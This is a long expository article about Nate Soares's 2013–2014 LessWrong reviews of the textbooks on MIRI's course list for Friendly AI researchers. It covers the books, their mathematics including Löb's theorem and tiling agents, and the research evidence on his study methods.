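# Nate Soares's Reviews of the MIRI Course List, 2013–2014

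## The course list and the reader who took it on

Nate Soares is a programmer who became a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and later its executive director. In 2013 MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI safe. Soares was still working for Google that August when he began teaching himself the mathematics on a reading list that MIRI staff had published for potential recruits. As he worked through the books, he reviewed them on LessWrong, a discussion site that many of MIRI's supporters read. By April 2014 he was a full-time MIRI researcher, and that November MIRI replaced the list with a guide he had written.

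### A mathematics problem

MIRI was itself fairly new to mathematics. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference it then sold. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places its shift from public outreach to mathematical research in 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser was executive director.

The research concerned what MIRI called "Friendly AI", a machine that could improve its own design until it far surpassed people and would still reliably do them good. MIRI was not trying to build one yet. Louie Helm, who worked there, explained why in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, a LessWrong post online by mid-January 2013. He had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but had come to see it as mostly a mathematics problem, because nobody had yet formalized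 most of the theory behind self-reference and decision-making.

Muehlhauser added in the comments that most of the open problems had not even got that far and were still philosophy. The job was to turn a vague question into a mathematical one and then solve it. As precedents, he cited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had turned "rationality" into a short set of axioms about preferences, and Claude Shannon, who had turned "information" into something one could calculate. So at that stage MIRI was looking for great mathematicians rather than great programmers.

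Soares later used chess to explain this order of work. In 1950 Shannon specified a procedure that would play perfect chess on a computer with unlimited power. No such computer existed, and it took nearly half a century for a practical program to beat Garry Kasparov. But later programmers knew from Shannon's procedure what they were trying to approximate. MIRI wanted a similarly precise statement of what a safe system would be, however impractical.

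Some of Helm's readers doubted this. One thought it was too early to speak of "fundamental" new mathematics when the subject was so confused, and Muehlhauser removed the word. Another argued that anyone who wants a machine to respect human values should study how brains implement those values, and called the plan to find a general theory first somewhat utopian. The objection has some force, but it concerns a different part of the problem from the one Soares was focused on in 2013, which was how a machine can trust its own reasoning.

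### What was on the list

Helm compiled the list with several MIRI interns. It covers 22 subjects. They looked up courses at four universities, online courses and textbooks for these subjects so that a motivated reader could work through the whole list alone. MIRI (2014) later called it "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers".

The list starts with cognitive science and the psychology of human error, moves on to programming and general mathematics, then to probability, machine learning and AI, and ends with the more abstract branches of logic. Helm commented briefly on each. He recommended functional programming, a style in which code computes values without altering anything elsewhere, because a machine can more easily check such programs for mistakes. He included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics, and a theorist might need to know what can be computed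 efficiently in it. He included a course on incompleteness because he expected a self-improving AI to need some way around the theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel. For model theory he offered only a joke, that whoever solved the self-reference problem would hear a neighbor admire her "nice bit of Model Theory".

Six further recommendations are not part of any course. They include MIRI's own papers, a book on global catastrophic risks, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

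Helm presumed that the course list, with prerequisites, came to more than a bachelor's degree. Soares later said that Helm had included anything that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI research, and had done so before MIRI turned to its technical questions. One commenter thought the list should have included game theory and the theory of voting, which an AI would need if it had to combine many people's preferences. Another commenter, a computer science graduate who had skipped most of the computing courses, thought a cursory knowledge of them was enough. He or she would have replaced one with cryptography, as a lesson in how far "provable security" had got after so much mathematical effort. Helm deliberately left out most philosophy because he had searched the course catalogs and judged most of the philosophy he found there to be badly wrong.

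He closed his introduction by inviting people who knew most of this material to talk to MIRI, which he said rarely heard from them.

### Where Soares started

Soares's own *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014) is the best account of what he knew beforehand. He had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics. He had programmed since 2002, at first on a pocket calculator, and professionally since 2008. At school he was two years ahead of his class in mathematics and won regional competitions, then chose not to pursue the subject. He wanted to save the world, and reasoned that this would take charisma, an understanding of the economy and a reliable source of cash.

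Soares gained a firm grounding in algorithms, data structures and discrete mathematics in college. Outside the computer science department, he took two mathematics courses, multivariable calculus and real analysis. He taught himself Haskell, a functional programming language, in 2008, and dabbled in type theory and category theory, two abstract fields closely related to it. In 2011 he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference. He had never formally studied mathematical logic.

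Soares had already studied several of the subjects on Helm's list, including functional programming and algorithms. In *Book Review: Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, Soares (2013) wrote that category theory had always looked to him like abstract nonsense, but that he had absorbed a little of it while learning type theory and playing with Haskell. He acknowledged that he "certainly wasn't starting from a blank slate".

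Soares mainly wanted to become able to work on the open problems of Friendly AI. He also wanted to provide data for other readers and the list's maintainers, but warned that he could speak only for his own experience.

In October 2013 a LessWrong commenter asked Soares why he trusted the list. The commenter wrote that it looked like a set of first directions for somebody who knew little, and that Soares's reviews showed he knew more than that. Soares answered that MIRI ran the research and kept the list, so the list was presumably somewhat relevant, but that he did not treat it as sacred. He was jumping to the subjects that seemed closest to current research, collecting suggestions from people near that research, and planning detours.

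### The logic behind the choice of books

The detours led toward a small region of mathematical logic, and a few ideas from it explain why.

A first-order language has symbols for objects and for relations between them, together with "and", "or", "not", "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The sentence ∀x ∃y (x < y) means that for every object there is a larger one. It is true of the whole numbers and false of the set {1, 2, 3}. A *model* of a sentence is a structure in which the sentence is true, and model theory is the study of such structures. Sentences often don't single out one structure. A commenter on Soares's *Mental Context for Model Theory* gave the example of the rational numbers and the real numbers. They are different structures, but exactly the same sentences are true of both if the language has only addition, zero, equality and the logical vocabulary.

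A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. In arithmetic, S means "the number after", so 1 is written S0 and 2 is written SS0. Two axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first turns the right-hand side into SS0. These steps prove that 1 + 1 = 2. A sentence is provable in a theory if some finite series of such steps ends in it. As the philosopher Sider explains in *Mathematical Logic*, Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof from those axioms.

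Gödel also found that a theory of arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number, which makes "P has a proof" a statement about numbers. Provability logic abbreviates that statement as □P.

Löb's theorem concerns a form of self-trust. One might expect a sensible theory to prove □P → P for every sentence P: if I can prove it, it is true. The theorem states that a sufficiently strong theory proves □P → P only when it already proves P itself. In symbols,

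□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the false sentence 0 = 1. A theory that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" has in effect proved its own consistency. By Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

The proof is short. Gödel's methods supply a self-referential sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to □L → P. If L is provable, then so is □L → P, and so is □L, because the theory can verify any proof that exists. Together those two give a proof of P. The theory can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □L → □P. If we also assume that it proves □P → P, then it proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So the theory proves L, therefore □L, and therefore P.

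This applies directly to an AI that rewrites itself. Such an AI might act only after proving, in some theory T, that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't foresee every choice the successor will make, so it has to argue in general that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. The second claim is □P → P for every P of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it proves every such action safe, including the disastrous ones.

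The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Theories can be arranged in a series, each adding to the one before it the assumption that the earlier one is trustworthy. An agent using the tenth theory can approve a successor using the ninth, which can approve one using the eighth, but eventually no weaker theory is left in the series. MIRI called the search for something better the study of *tiling agents*, because it wanted a design that could approve copies of itself indefinitely, as a tile repeats across a floor. The agent that acts only on proofs was a toy model, as MIRI's researchers recognized, but a safe self-modifying AI would presumably need some answer to the same question.

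The reading order follows from this. Soares described category theory and set theory as warm-ups for model theory, which was new to him and which MIRI used in its work on tiling. Muehlhauser pointed him to texts on provability logic, which is well suited to expressing Löb's theorem. One was *Computability and Logic*, which Soares noted in his review was not on the course list.

### The timeline

By Soares's account, he read seven textbooks between 11 August and 12 December 2013 and finished five of them. Some of the dates below are approximate, but the order is known because he usually began a review by naming the previous book. *Heuristics and Biases* came first, *Cognitive Science* second, and *Naïve Set Theory* directly after category theory.

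| Date | Book or post |
|---|---|
| 11 August 2013 | Intensive study begins |
| By mid-September 2013 | Reviews of *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of 42 psychology papers, and of José Luis Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science* |
| 19 September 2013 | Review of Benjamin Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* |
| September or October 2013 | Review of Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* |
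| Autumn 2013 | First half of Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory*; post "Mental Context for Model Theory" |
| Autumn 2013 | *Computability and Logic*, by Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey |
| By 12 December 2013 | First half of George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (no review); MIRI's papers on probabilistic logic and tiling agents |
| Early January 2014 | Post "The mechanics of my recent productivity" |
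| 9 January 2014 | Post "Habitual Productivity" |
| 12 January 2014 | Post "Deregulating Distraction, Moving Towards the Goal, and Level Hopping" |
| 30 January 2014 | Post "On saving the world" |
| 17 February 2014 | Review of Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* |

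## What the reviews said about each book

Soares's six full reviews followed much the same plan. He summarized the chapters, listed his complaints, and advised on who should read the book, which chapters they could skip, and often whether it belonged on the course list. For category theory and set theory, he also asked whether people should learn the subject at all. He mostly told casual readers not to bother, and thought armchair mathematicians would have more fun with group theory or information theory.

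### Two books of psychology

*Heuristics and Biases*, edited by Thomas Gilovich, Dale Griffin and Daniel Kahneman, collects 42 papers on how people misjudge things. Soares summarized every one, often adding a line of practical advice. Many of the papers concern people's tendency to judge how likely a story is by how well it fits. In one example, people consider five murder suspects one at a time. With little evidence against anyone, they give each suspect a low probability. When they are told of a motive for each suspect, they raise all five probabilities, although the total should still be 100%. When they consider all five suspects together, they correctly give each one 20%.

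People also neglect the amount of evidence. Soares explained to a commenter that people find five heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a biased coin than 55% heads in 1,000 tosses. The 1,000 tosses are actually stronger evidence, because a fair coin gives 550 or more heads less than once in a thousand tries, while it gives five heads in a row once in 32.

Soares's favorite paper compared clinicians with a statistical rule for classifying psychoses. By his account, the rule was right 82% of the time and the average expert 69%. Experts who could see the rule's answers still did worse than the rule, because they sometimes overrode it. The last paper, on experts whose forecasts fail, worried him more. Such experts tend to say that the event almost happened, and to patch their model instead of asking whether they need a different one. Soares recognized himself in this, since he had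 many models that he was known to defend.

Soares also found the book very dry ("Dry like old sand. On Venus.") and thought summaries would be enough for casual readers. He picked out 17 papers for LessWrong readers. A commenter who had recommended 12 noticed that the two selections overlapped about as much as chance would predict. They share four papers, and random selections of those sizes would share about five. Soares replied that he had marked what surprised him because he assumed his readers already knew the famous biases, and that he would have chosen very differently for newcomers.

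Soares strongly disliked the next book, José Luis Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science*, which was first on the course list. He advised people to avoid it and MIRI to replace it. Bermúdez explained simple things at length (one exercise asks for the truth table of OR), reported debates without much data, and didn't commit to conclusions. Soares thought 80% of the book could be cut without loss. He added that he may have been biased because a previous owner had highlighted his copy badly, and he couldn't help reading the highlighted phrases loudly in his head.

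He also objected that Bermúdez took seriously two ideas that Soares considered silly. One was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The other was philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to us but without conscious experience. This complaint is weaker than the rest because both ideas are among the best-known arguments in the philosophy of mind, and a survey that touches on philosophy would have to cover them, whatever its author thinks of them.

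Soares still learned something from the book, and was surprised by results on the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing E, C, 4 and 5, and must turn over whichever cards could break the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 5, but most people turn over the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. In another version, a police officer in a bar must check that everyone drinking alcohol is at least 21. The four people are a beer-drinker, a Coke-drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. The logic is identical, but few people check the 25-year-old's drink. People seem to do much better when they are looking for cheaters, which some researchers take as evidence that the brain has a specialized module for detecting them.

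In the comments on Soares's review, Muehlhauser replied that he had been recommending Bermúdez to beginners, and that Soares had a bad time with it partly because he wasn't one. He offered to update the list if anyone could name something better, then skimmed one alternative and decided that Soares would dislike it even more. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, doubted that a good general textbook was possible. The field includes AI, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and several kinds of psychology, so an author has to leave large gaps or treat everything superficially. Sotala suggested separate books for each field. Soares came to agree, and conceded that the book he had hoped for might not exist yet.

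In January 2014, Soares wrote that neither book had been particularly relevant to MIRI's research at the time, though he had found *Heuristics and Biases* quite useful.

### Category theory and set theory

The next two books are very short, about 80 and 100 pages, and Soares liked both for not wasting his time.

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing one arrow with the next. Sets and the functions between them form a category. Category theory describes things only by how their arrows compose, without looking inside the objects. For example, a one-to-one function is usually defined as one that never sends two different elements to the same place, but the categorical definition uses cancellation. An arrow f is a *monomorphism* if f∘g = f∘h always implies g = h. For sets, the monomorphisms are exactly the one-to-one functions. Suppose f sends two different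 elements, a and b, to the same place. Let g be the function that always gives a, and h the one that always gives b. Then f∘g = f∘h although g and h differ, so f isn't a monomorphism. Reversing all the arrows in the definition gives an *epimorphism*, which for sets is a function that reaches every element of its target.

Benjamin Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* starts from definitions. Soares got most of his benefit from the exercises, and the first five alone cleared up a handful of misconceptions. The material made sense to him once he learned that a diagram commutes when all paths from one point to another compose to the same arrow. He recommended the first two chapters to motivated readers who already knew the basic idea and were comfortable with functional programming or set theory.

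He also warned ordinary programmers to take the title literally, because the book is written for computer scientists. Soares thought Pierce assumed knowledge of proof-writing, set theory, functional programming and denotational semantics (the mathematical study of what programs mean), although *Books : reviews*, a page on the University of York's website, reproduces a description of the book as "assuming a minimum of mathematical preparation". He also found the book too terse in places. Pierce introduces adjoint functors, a central idea of the subject, and then refers persevering readers to a standard textbook for alternative treatments. He names representability as another key concept but does not discuss it at length. Soares ended by regretting that the book left out "Representation Theory", but he presumably meant representability, since representation theory is a different subject that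 studies algebraic structures by means of matrices.

Another reader of MIRI's list had much the same experience in 2014. Reviewing *Basic category theory for computer scientists* on Hardcover, this reader called it a solid introduction, maybe too terse, and complained that Pierce never indicates why anyone would want to know category theory.

Some commenters on Soares's review wondered about that too. Risto Saarelma quoted advice from mathematicians to study group theory, linear algebra and topology first, because category theory generalizes from them and makes little sense without examples. Yudkowsky answered sarcastically that textbooks do give examples. Another commenter pointed out that an example from topology doesn't help someone who has never studied topology. Saarelma had looked through several textbooks and still had basically no idea what the subject was for. Jonathan Graehl, who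 had worked through Pierce's book and understood it, thought that recommending it to people who wanted to program AI was cargo-cult behavior. When somebody asked about the connection with Friendly AI, the only reply quoted the course list's suggestion that category theory might help import tools for problems of self-reference. Soares thought the subject had been worth learning, but he describes himself as "the sort of person who delights in clean abstractions".

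Soares had more complaints about Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, though he was pleased with it overall. The book was published in 1960, and he thought a modern introduction could have taught him more relevant mathematics in the same time. The notation also annoyed him. For example, 2^ω can mean either the set of all functions from the natural numbers to a two-element set or a particular ordinal, a number that marks a position in an ordering. The set of functions is larger, because its members can't be listed as first, second, third and so on, as the ordinal's can. Halmos admits such inconsistencies but leaves them in place. One commenter found this useful because it forces the reader to understand what is going on.

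Soares complained that Halmos presents axioms as facts, rather than as tools for specifying which structures one is talking about. The axiom of choice, for example, states that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can select one member from each. Infinitely many pairs of shoes don't require the axiom, because the rule "take the left shoe" specifies a selection. There is no such rule for infinitely many pairs of identical socks, but the axiom states that a selection exists anyway.

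Soares considered "is the axiom of choice true?" a badly formed question. If the other standard axioms are consistent, they neither prove the axiom nor refute it, so mathematicians can work with it or without it. With it, they can prove the convenient result that every vector space has a basis, but also the alarming one that a solid ball splits into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Soares wanted to know each axiom's drawbacks, what it lets mathematicians prove, and what weaker versions are available. Halmos just adopts the axiom of choice. In his defense, he was writing before Paul Cohen completed the proof, in 1963, that the other axioms don't settle the matter. A commenter, MrMind, added that many set theorists share Halmos's attitude and regard their axioms as describing something real. So Soares was partly objecting to a philosophical position,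 which a newer textbook might share.

Soares was also surprised that Halmos writes his proofs in English and never uses ∃ or ∀. In the comments on Soares's review, Tyrrell McAllister explained that published mathematics tends to avoid logical symbols unless the author has set up a formal language with explicit rules. Soares asked whether people frowned on formal set theory too, and learned that the "naive" in *Naive Set Theory* means "not formal". McAllister said that naive set theorists assume a set exists for whatever condition they need, and hope to avoid paradoxes such as Bertrand Russell's, in which the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Halmos is more careful. His axiom of specification only picks out members of an existing set, which blocks Russell's construction.

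Soares tentatively advised readers to find a similarly terse book from the last twenty years, and a commenter suggested Shen and Vereshchagin's 116-page *Basic Set Theory* (2002). Muehlhauser said MIRI would look at it. But in January 2014 Soares still advised people with his background to start with Halmos.

### Computability and Logic

Soares read George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey's *Computability and Logic* as a detour to learn provability logic, which the last chapter covers. He found that chapter rushed and told people not to buy the book for it, "no matter what Luke tells you". He enjoyed the rest so much that he recommended adding the book to the course list. He had planned to skim the first 18 chapters but slowed down because they were fun.

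He especially liked the way the authors derive the halting problem from diagonalization. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a fixed set of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. Its instructions are a finite string of symbols, so one can put all Turing machines in a numbered list: M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Now imagine a table of what each machine does with each number as input. It might begin like this:

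| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| M₂ | halts | **runs forever** | runs forever |
| M₃ | runs forever | halts | **halts** |

Suppose some machine could work out any entry in this table. Then one could use it to build another machine, D, which takes a number n, runs forever if Mₙ halts on input n, and halts if Mₙ runs forever. D differs from M₁ on input 1, from M₂ on input 2, and so on down the diagonal, so it isn't in the list. But the list contains every Turing machine, so D can't exist, and neither can the machine that works out the entries. So no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

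The book then gives sentences of first-order logic that describe a Turing machine, and another sentence that means "this machine halts". A procedure that could always tell whether a set of sentences implies another sentence would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Plenty of books state this result, but Soares liked that here he could play with the actual encoding. He also enjoyed a later chapter, which shows that logic with only one-place relations, such as "x is red", is decidable, but that adding a single two-place relation, such as "x is taller than y", makes it undecidable.

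Soares's summary contains one real mistake. The recursive functions are the ones that a Turing machine can compute, and he says that the authors build them from five ingredients:

- **Zero**, which always returns 0.
- **Successor**, which adds 1.
- **Identity** functions, which return one of their inputs.
- **Composition**, which feeds the output of some functions into another.
- **Minimization**, which searches for the first input that makes a function return 0.

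He calls everything built from the first four "primitive recursive", but the list leaves out primitive recursion, the operation the class is named after. It defines a function by its value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. The two axioms for addition in formal arithmetic work this way. The first gives x + 0, and the second gets each further sum from the previous one.

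Without primitive recursion, one can't even add two numbers. Zero gives a constant, an identity function gives one of its inputs, and successor adds 1 to its input. Composing these functions produces only a constant or one input plus a constant. For example, applying successor seven times gives x + 7, but x + y depends on both inputs, so composition can't produce it. Minimization doesn't help, because when applied to one of these functions it either returns 0 immediately or never returns anything.

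Soares probably made the mistake by accident. He compares the primitive recursive functions to BlooP, a programming language in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which every loop has a limit set in advance, and primitive recursion supplies such loops. Still, a newcomer relying on his summary would have learned the wrong definition.

Soares recommended chapters 1 to 8 to nearly everyone, and chapters 9 to 18 to anyone who wanted to understand incompleteness properly. He considered the remaining nine optional, less polished and full of typos. One commenter asked what the book would add to the two on computability and logic that MIRI already listed, by Cutland and Mendelson. Soares said he hadn't read those yet and should probably hold off on suggestions about the list until he had.

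### Linear Algebra Done Right

Soares reviewed Sheldon Axler's textbook in February 2014, after his first MIRI workshop. He had learned linear algebra in college as part of a discrete mathematics course, mostly by memorizing procedures. He could get the right answers but wanted to know why the methods worked.

For example, Soares learned that a matrix records what a linear map does to basis vectors. A linear map respects addition and scaling, so T(av + bw) = aT(v) + bT(w), and its values on the basis vectors determine all its other values. Suppose T sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (0, 3). Then it must send (4, 5) to 4(2, 1) + 5(0, 3) = (8, 19). The matrix of T has (2, 1) and (0, 3) as its columns.

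Axler leaves determinants until the last chapter, though many courses teach them early as a recipe. By then the reader knows about eigenvectors, the vectors that a map only stretches or shrinks, and eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. The map above stretches (0, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 2, so its determinant, the product of its eigenvalues, is 6. Soares thought it was enough to understand this and know that one can calculate determinants from any matrix, without worrying too much about the recipe. He advised people to read chapters 3, 5 and 6 closely and do the exercises, and he thought the book deserved its place on the list.

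A commenter who had learned the subject from Axler's book in a university course agreed that it was excellent, but said it isn't enough by itself because students need more practice in computation. The lack of practice matters more for a newcomer than it did for Soares, who could already do the calculations. The same commenter thought the book had worked for the best students in the class, and that the others wouldn't have read any textbook.

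### A reader with a head start

In his review of Halmos, Soares told readers to take his reviews "with a grain of salt", since he was a sample of one and had read no similar textbooks. He thought any other category theory book with exercises might have served him as well as Pierce's. So he could report that a book had worked for him, but not whether another would have worked better, which the maintainers of a reading list also need to know.

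Soares had also met all four of the mathematical subjects before, at least indirectly, so his advice to beginners was guesswork. When a sixteen-year-old asked whether *Computability and Logic* was readable with secondary school mathematics, Soares said it definitely was. Another commenter had borrowed the book and followed the first chapter, but couldn't do even the first exercise. Soares conceded that he was probably underestimating the difficulty, especially of the early chapters on computation, his own area of expertise. He offered to go through the exercises with the commenter.

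When Soares finished Halmos's book, he warned that his next review, on model theory, would take longer than the first four because he knew much less about the subject.

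## How he studied, and what Model Theory taught him

Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory* was the first book Soares didn't finish. He put it aside after three weeks, with about half unread, because he wanted to study other subjects before December. Instead of a review, he wrote three posts: an introduction to the ideas readers need before starting the book, a summary of what he had learned, and advice on studying hard subjects alone.

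### Logic, language, theory and model

The introduction mostly covers four concepts that had been fuzzy to Soares and that he had to separate before the book made sense. His main example was the theory of order.

A *logic* supplies general symbols such as "not" and "for all", and rules for building sentences with them. One rule is that "not" in front of a sentence makes another sentence. A *language* supplies the remaining symbols. To discuss order one needs only ≤. A *theory* is a set of sentences in the language, and the theory of order has three:

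- ∀x (x ≤ x)
- ∀x ∀y (if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z)

The positive whole numbers in their usual order are a *model* of this theory. The same numbers are also a model if "x ≤ y" means that x divides y exactly. Every number divides itself, two different numbers can't divide each other, and since 2 divides 6 and 6 divides 30, 2 divides 30. But some other sentences are true in one model and false in the other. "For any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x" is true in the usual order and false for division, because neither 2 nor 3 divides the other.

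Soares also considered the sentence ∃x ¬(x ≤ x), "something is not ≤ itself". It contradicts the theory, so it is false in every model of the theory, but it is still a sentence of the language, because the logic's rules only govern how sentences are built. He kept forgetting that every sentence in the language is either true or false in a given model, even if the theory leaves it open. As a programmer, he was used to functions that give no answer for some inputs.

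This resolved an old irritation for Soares, who remembered gnashing his teeth with boredom when teachers announced that x ≤ x, which seemed too obvious to mention. He now thought the teachers had explained it backwards. The symbol ≤ makes people think of order, so mathematicians should not use it for a relation until they have shown that the relation behaves like an order.

His definition of a model was less successful. He called it a structure that assigns a truth value to each sentence, and a commenter objected that this is what a model does, not what it is. A model is a collection of objects with operations and relations on them, so the commenter counted the rationals and the reals as different models, although the same sentences about addition are true of both. The commenter found the definition especially confusing because Soares's next post discussed the size of models, and the commenter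 didn't see what size a rule for assigning truth values could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* supports the commenter, describing the subject as the study of interpretation by means of set-theoretic structures.

Soares first replied that the commenter had "is" and "does" backwards, then acknowledged that his view was non-standard and that he should have given concrete examples from the start. He added the rationals and the reals to the post but kept his definition. The definition had already confused at least one reader, who wondered why one couldn't make a model by declaring the three axioms and ∃x ¬(x ≤ x) all true. This doesn't work because a model has to contain objects, and the first axiom requires each object to be ≤ itself.

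Soares also misstated Euclid's fifth postulate when he used its story to introduce model theory. He took it to mean that parallel lines don't intersect, which commenters told him is true by definition. Given a line and a point that isn't on it, the other four postulates already guarantee a parallel through the point, and the fifth in effect adds that there is only one. In hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many, although the other four postulates still hold. The hyperbolic case suits Soares's purpose better than his own version did, because he wanted to show that axioms can fit things their author never had in mind. But the post still contains his original sentence.

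### Three readings and a text file

Soares wrote *On learning difficult things* about ten weeks into his studies. Before *Model Theory*, he had never read a textbook chapter that made no sense to him at all. He needed about three passes for each of its chapters. On the first, he looked up unfamiliar terms and checked the proofs step by step, and came to believe the results without understanding them. On the second, he worked out what the theorems meant. Their sequence still seemed arbitrary, so he read the chapter again to see what problem they solved and why anyone would state these theorems rather than others.

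For example, understanding the compactness theorem, a central result of model theory, requires all three. The theorem states that if every finite set of sentences from a theory has a model, then the whole theory has a model. A student can check a proof of it without being able to put the result into words, or put it into words without seeing the point.

One can start with every sentence of arithmetic that is true of the whole numbers, then add a new symbol, c, and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of any finite selection from this collection, with c as some number larger than the ones mentioned. By the theorem, the entire collection has a model too, and in that model c is larger than every ordinary number. So even a complete list of the truths of arithmetic doesn't single out the whole numbers.

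Soares did exercises throughout, and skipped those he found tedious and was sure he could do. When he couldn't solve one, he left it for a while, then restated the problem and all the relevant material in his own words. If that didn't work either, he at least knew what to ask on a mathematics forum. But after reading some chapters of *Model Theory*, he couldn't do the problems at all. He then wrote an explanation of the chapter in a text file, sketching each proof and saying why it mattered. This showed him where he only thought he had learned something, and often turned an "unapproachable" problem into an easy one.

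The reviews served much the same purpose. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares says he started a new book as soon as he finished one, and usually drafted the finished book's review the following Sunday. He then edited in the mornings and studied in the evenings until the review was ready.

Soares's main advice was to study with a friend, though he studied alone because nobody he knew had the time or patience. He lost hours to trivial mistakes, such as misreading a symbol, that a friend could have corrected in seconds. The friend could help without knowing more than he did, as long as they made different mistakes.

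One commenter thought that struggling through a book like this was the wrong approach. In the commenter's experience, material that needs three readings takes longer to learn, is never learned fluently and is forgotten sooner. The commenter recommended reading the easiest book that contains something new, and repeating this until the hard book has become easy. Soares partly agreed. He thought he should have read a logic textbook first, and found the one he read afterwards a "cakewalk", though *Model Theory* may have been what made it so easy. In January he advised people with a background like his to read *Computability and Logic* before the first two chapters of *Model Theory*.

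### What psychologists have found about these methods

*Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the research on ten study techniques and rated the usefulness of each. Four of the techniques resemble what Soares did.

| What Soares did | Closest technique | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Practice testing | High |
| Explaining to a text file | Self-explanation | Moderate |
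| Writing reviews | Summarization | Low |
| Reading chapters three times | Rereading | Low |

The low rating for rereading may not apply to Soares, because the experiments behind it were very different from what he was doing. In an early one, students read a passage about making leather or about Australian history up to four times in a row, and ten minutes later filled in words missing from the text. The more times they had read it, the better they did. In most of the later experiments that tested several rereadings, the second reading gave most of the benefit. Dunlosky and colleagues found that the evidence on comprehension was mixed, and that no experiment had used material from a real course. The researchers were mostly measuring how much people remember of a text they could follow the first time, whereas Soares couldn't follow his on a first reading.

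His later passes look more like self-explanation, because he was asking what each theorem meant and why it was there. In one experiment, ninth graders read a geometry theorem they hadn't yet studied in class. Half had to stop every line or two and ask themselves what was new, what it meant and what they still didn't understand. The others just thought aloud. On a test the following week, the self-explainers did better on less familiar problems, but not on problems similar to the ones they had studied. Another experiment used the card-selection task that had surprised Soares in Bermúdez's book. People who explained their choices while practicing on concrete versions later did much better on abstract ones.

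Self-explanation is slow, however. In one study, it raised the time people spent on a text from 66 minutes to 125. In another, children who solved twice as many problems without explaining anything did about as well as those who explained. But Soares turned to his text file when he couldn't solve the problems, so extra exercises weren't really an alternative for him.

The case for exercises is stronger. *Test Experience, Direct Instruction, and Their Combination Promote Accurate Beliefs* describes an experiment in which students read a short passage about sea otters or the sun, then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Those who reread it remembered more after five minutes, but less after two days or a week. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* reports that three meta-analyses of such experiments, including *Rethinking the Use of Tests* by Adesope, Trevisan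 and Sundararajan (2017), put the average benefit of practice tests at 0.50 to 0.61 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above roughly 70% of the others. The benefit depends on how often people get the answers right, and it seems to be larger when somebody tells them the correct answer. That fits Soares's habit of explaining a chapter before he attempted problems he couldn't yet do, and it is another reason to want a study partner.

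Still, learning about sea otters is very different from learning model theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Ten Learning Techniques* (Donoghue and Hattie, 2021) combined 242 studies of the techniques that Dunlosky and colleagues had reviewed. Practice testing again ranked near the top, along with spreading study over time, and summarization ranked near the bottom. But most of the studies measured surface or factual learning, and Donoghue and Hattie urge caution in applying the results to deeper learning. So the research supports Soares's use of exercises and, less firmly, his use of explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether a person should read a baffling chapter three times.

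### Five hundred hours

Soares estimated that he studied for slightly less than 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December. He studied 30 to 40 hours a week, except in November, when he managed only 5 to 15 and also took part in National Novel Writing Month. His estimate is consistent with those rates, which give a total of about 420 to 600 hours before subtracting a few short trips and a week he took off before *Model Theory*.

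On a normal weekday, Soares studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening. On a weekend day, he studied for 8 to 12 hours "on and off". He kept one evening and one weekend day free, which makes a total of 30 to 38 hours a week.

It is less clear whether he counted the hours he set aside or only those he spent studying. He spent only 30–50% of the time he set aside for *Model Theory* actually studying. He guessed that his usual figure was around 80%, though he hadn't measured it. When he met a surprising or difficult idea, he often read fiction or dealt with email before he could face it. At other times he felt wide awake but couldn't follow simple proofs until he had rested. If the 500 hours are hours set aside, about 100 of them went to *Model Theory* and yielded 30 to 50 hours of study, while the other 400 yielded about 320.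 He would then have studied for about 360 hours in total.

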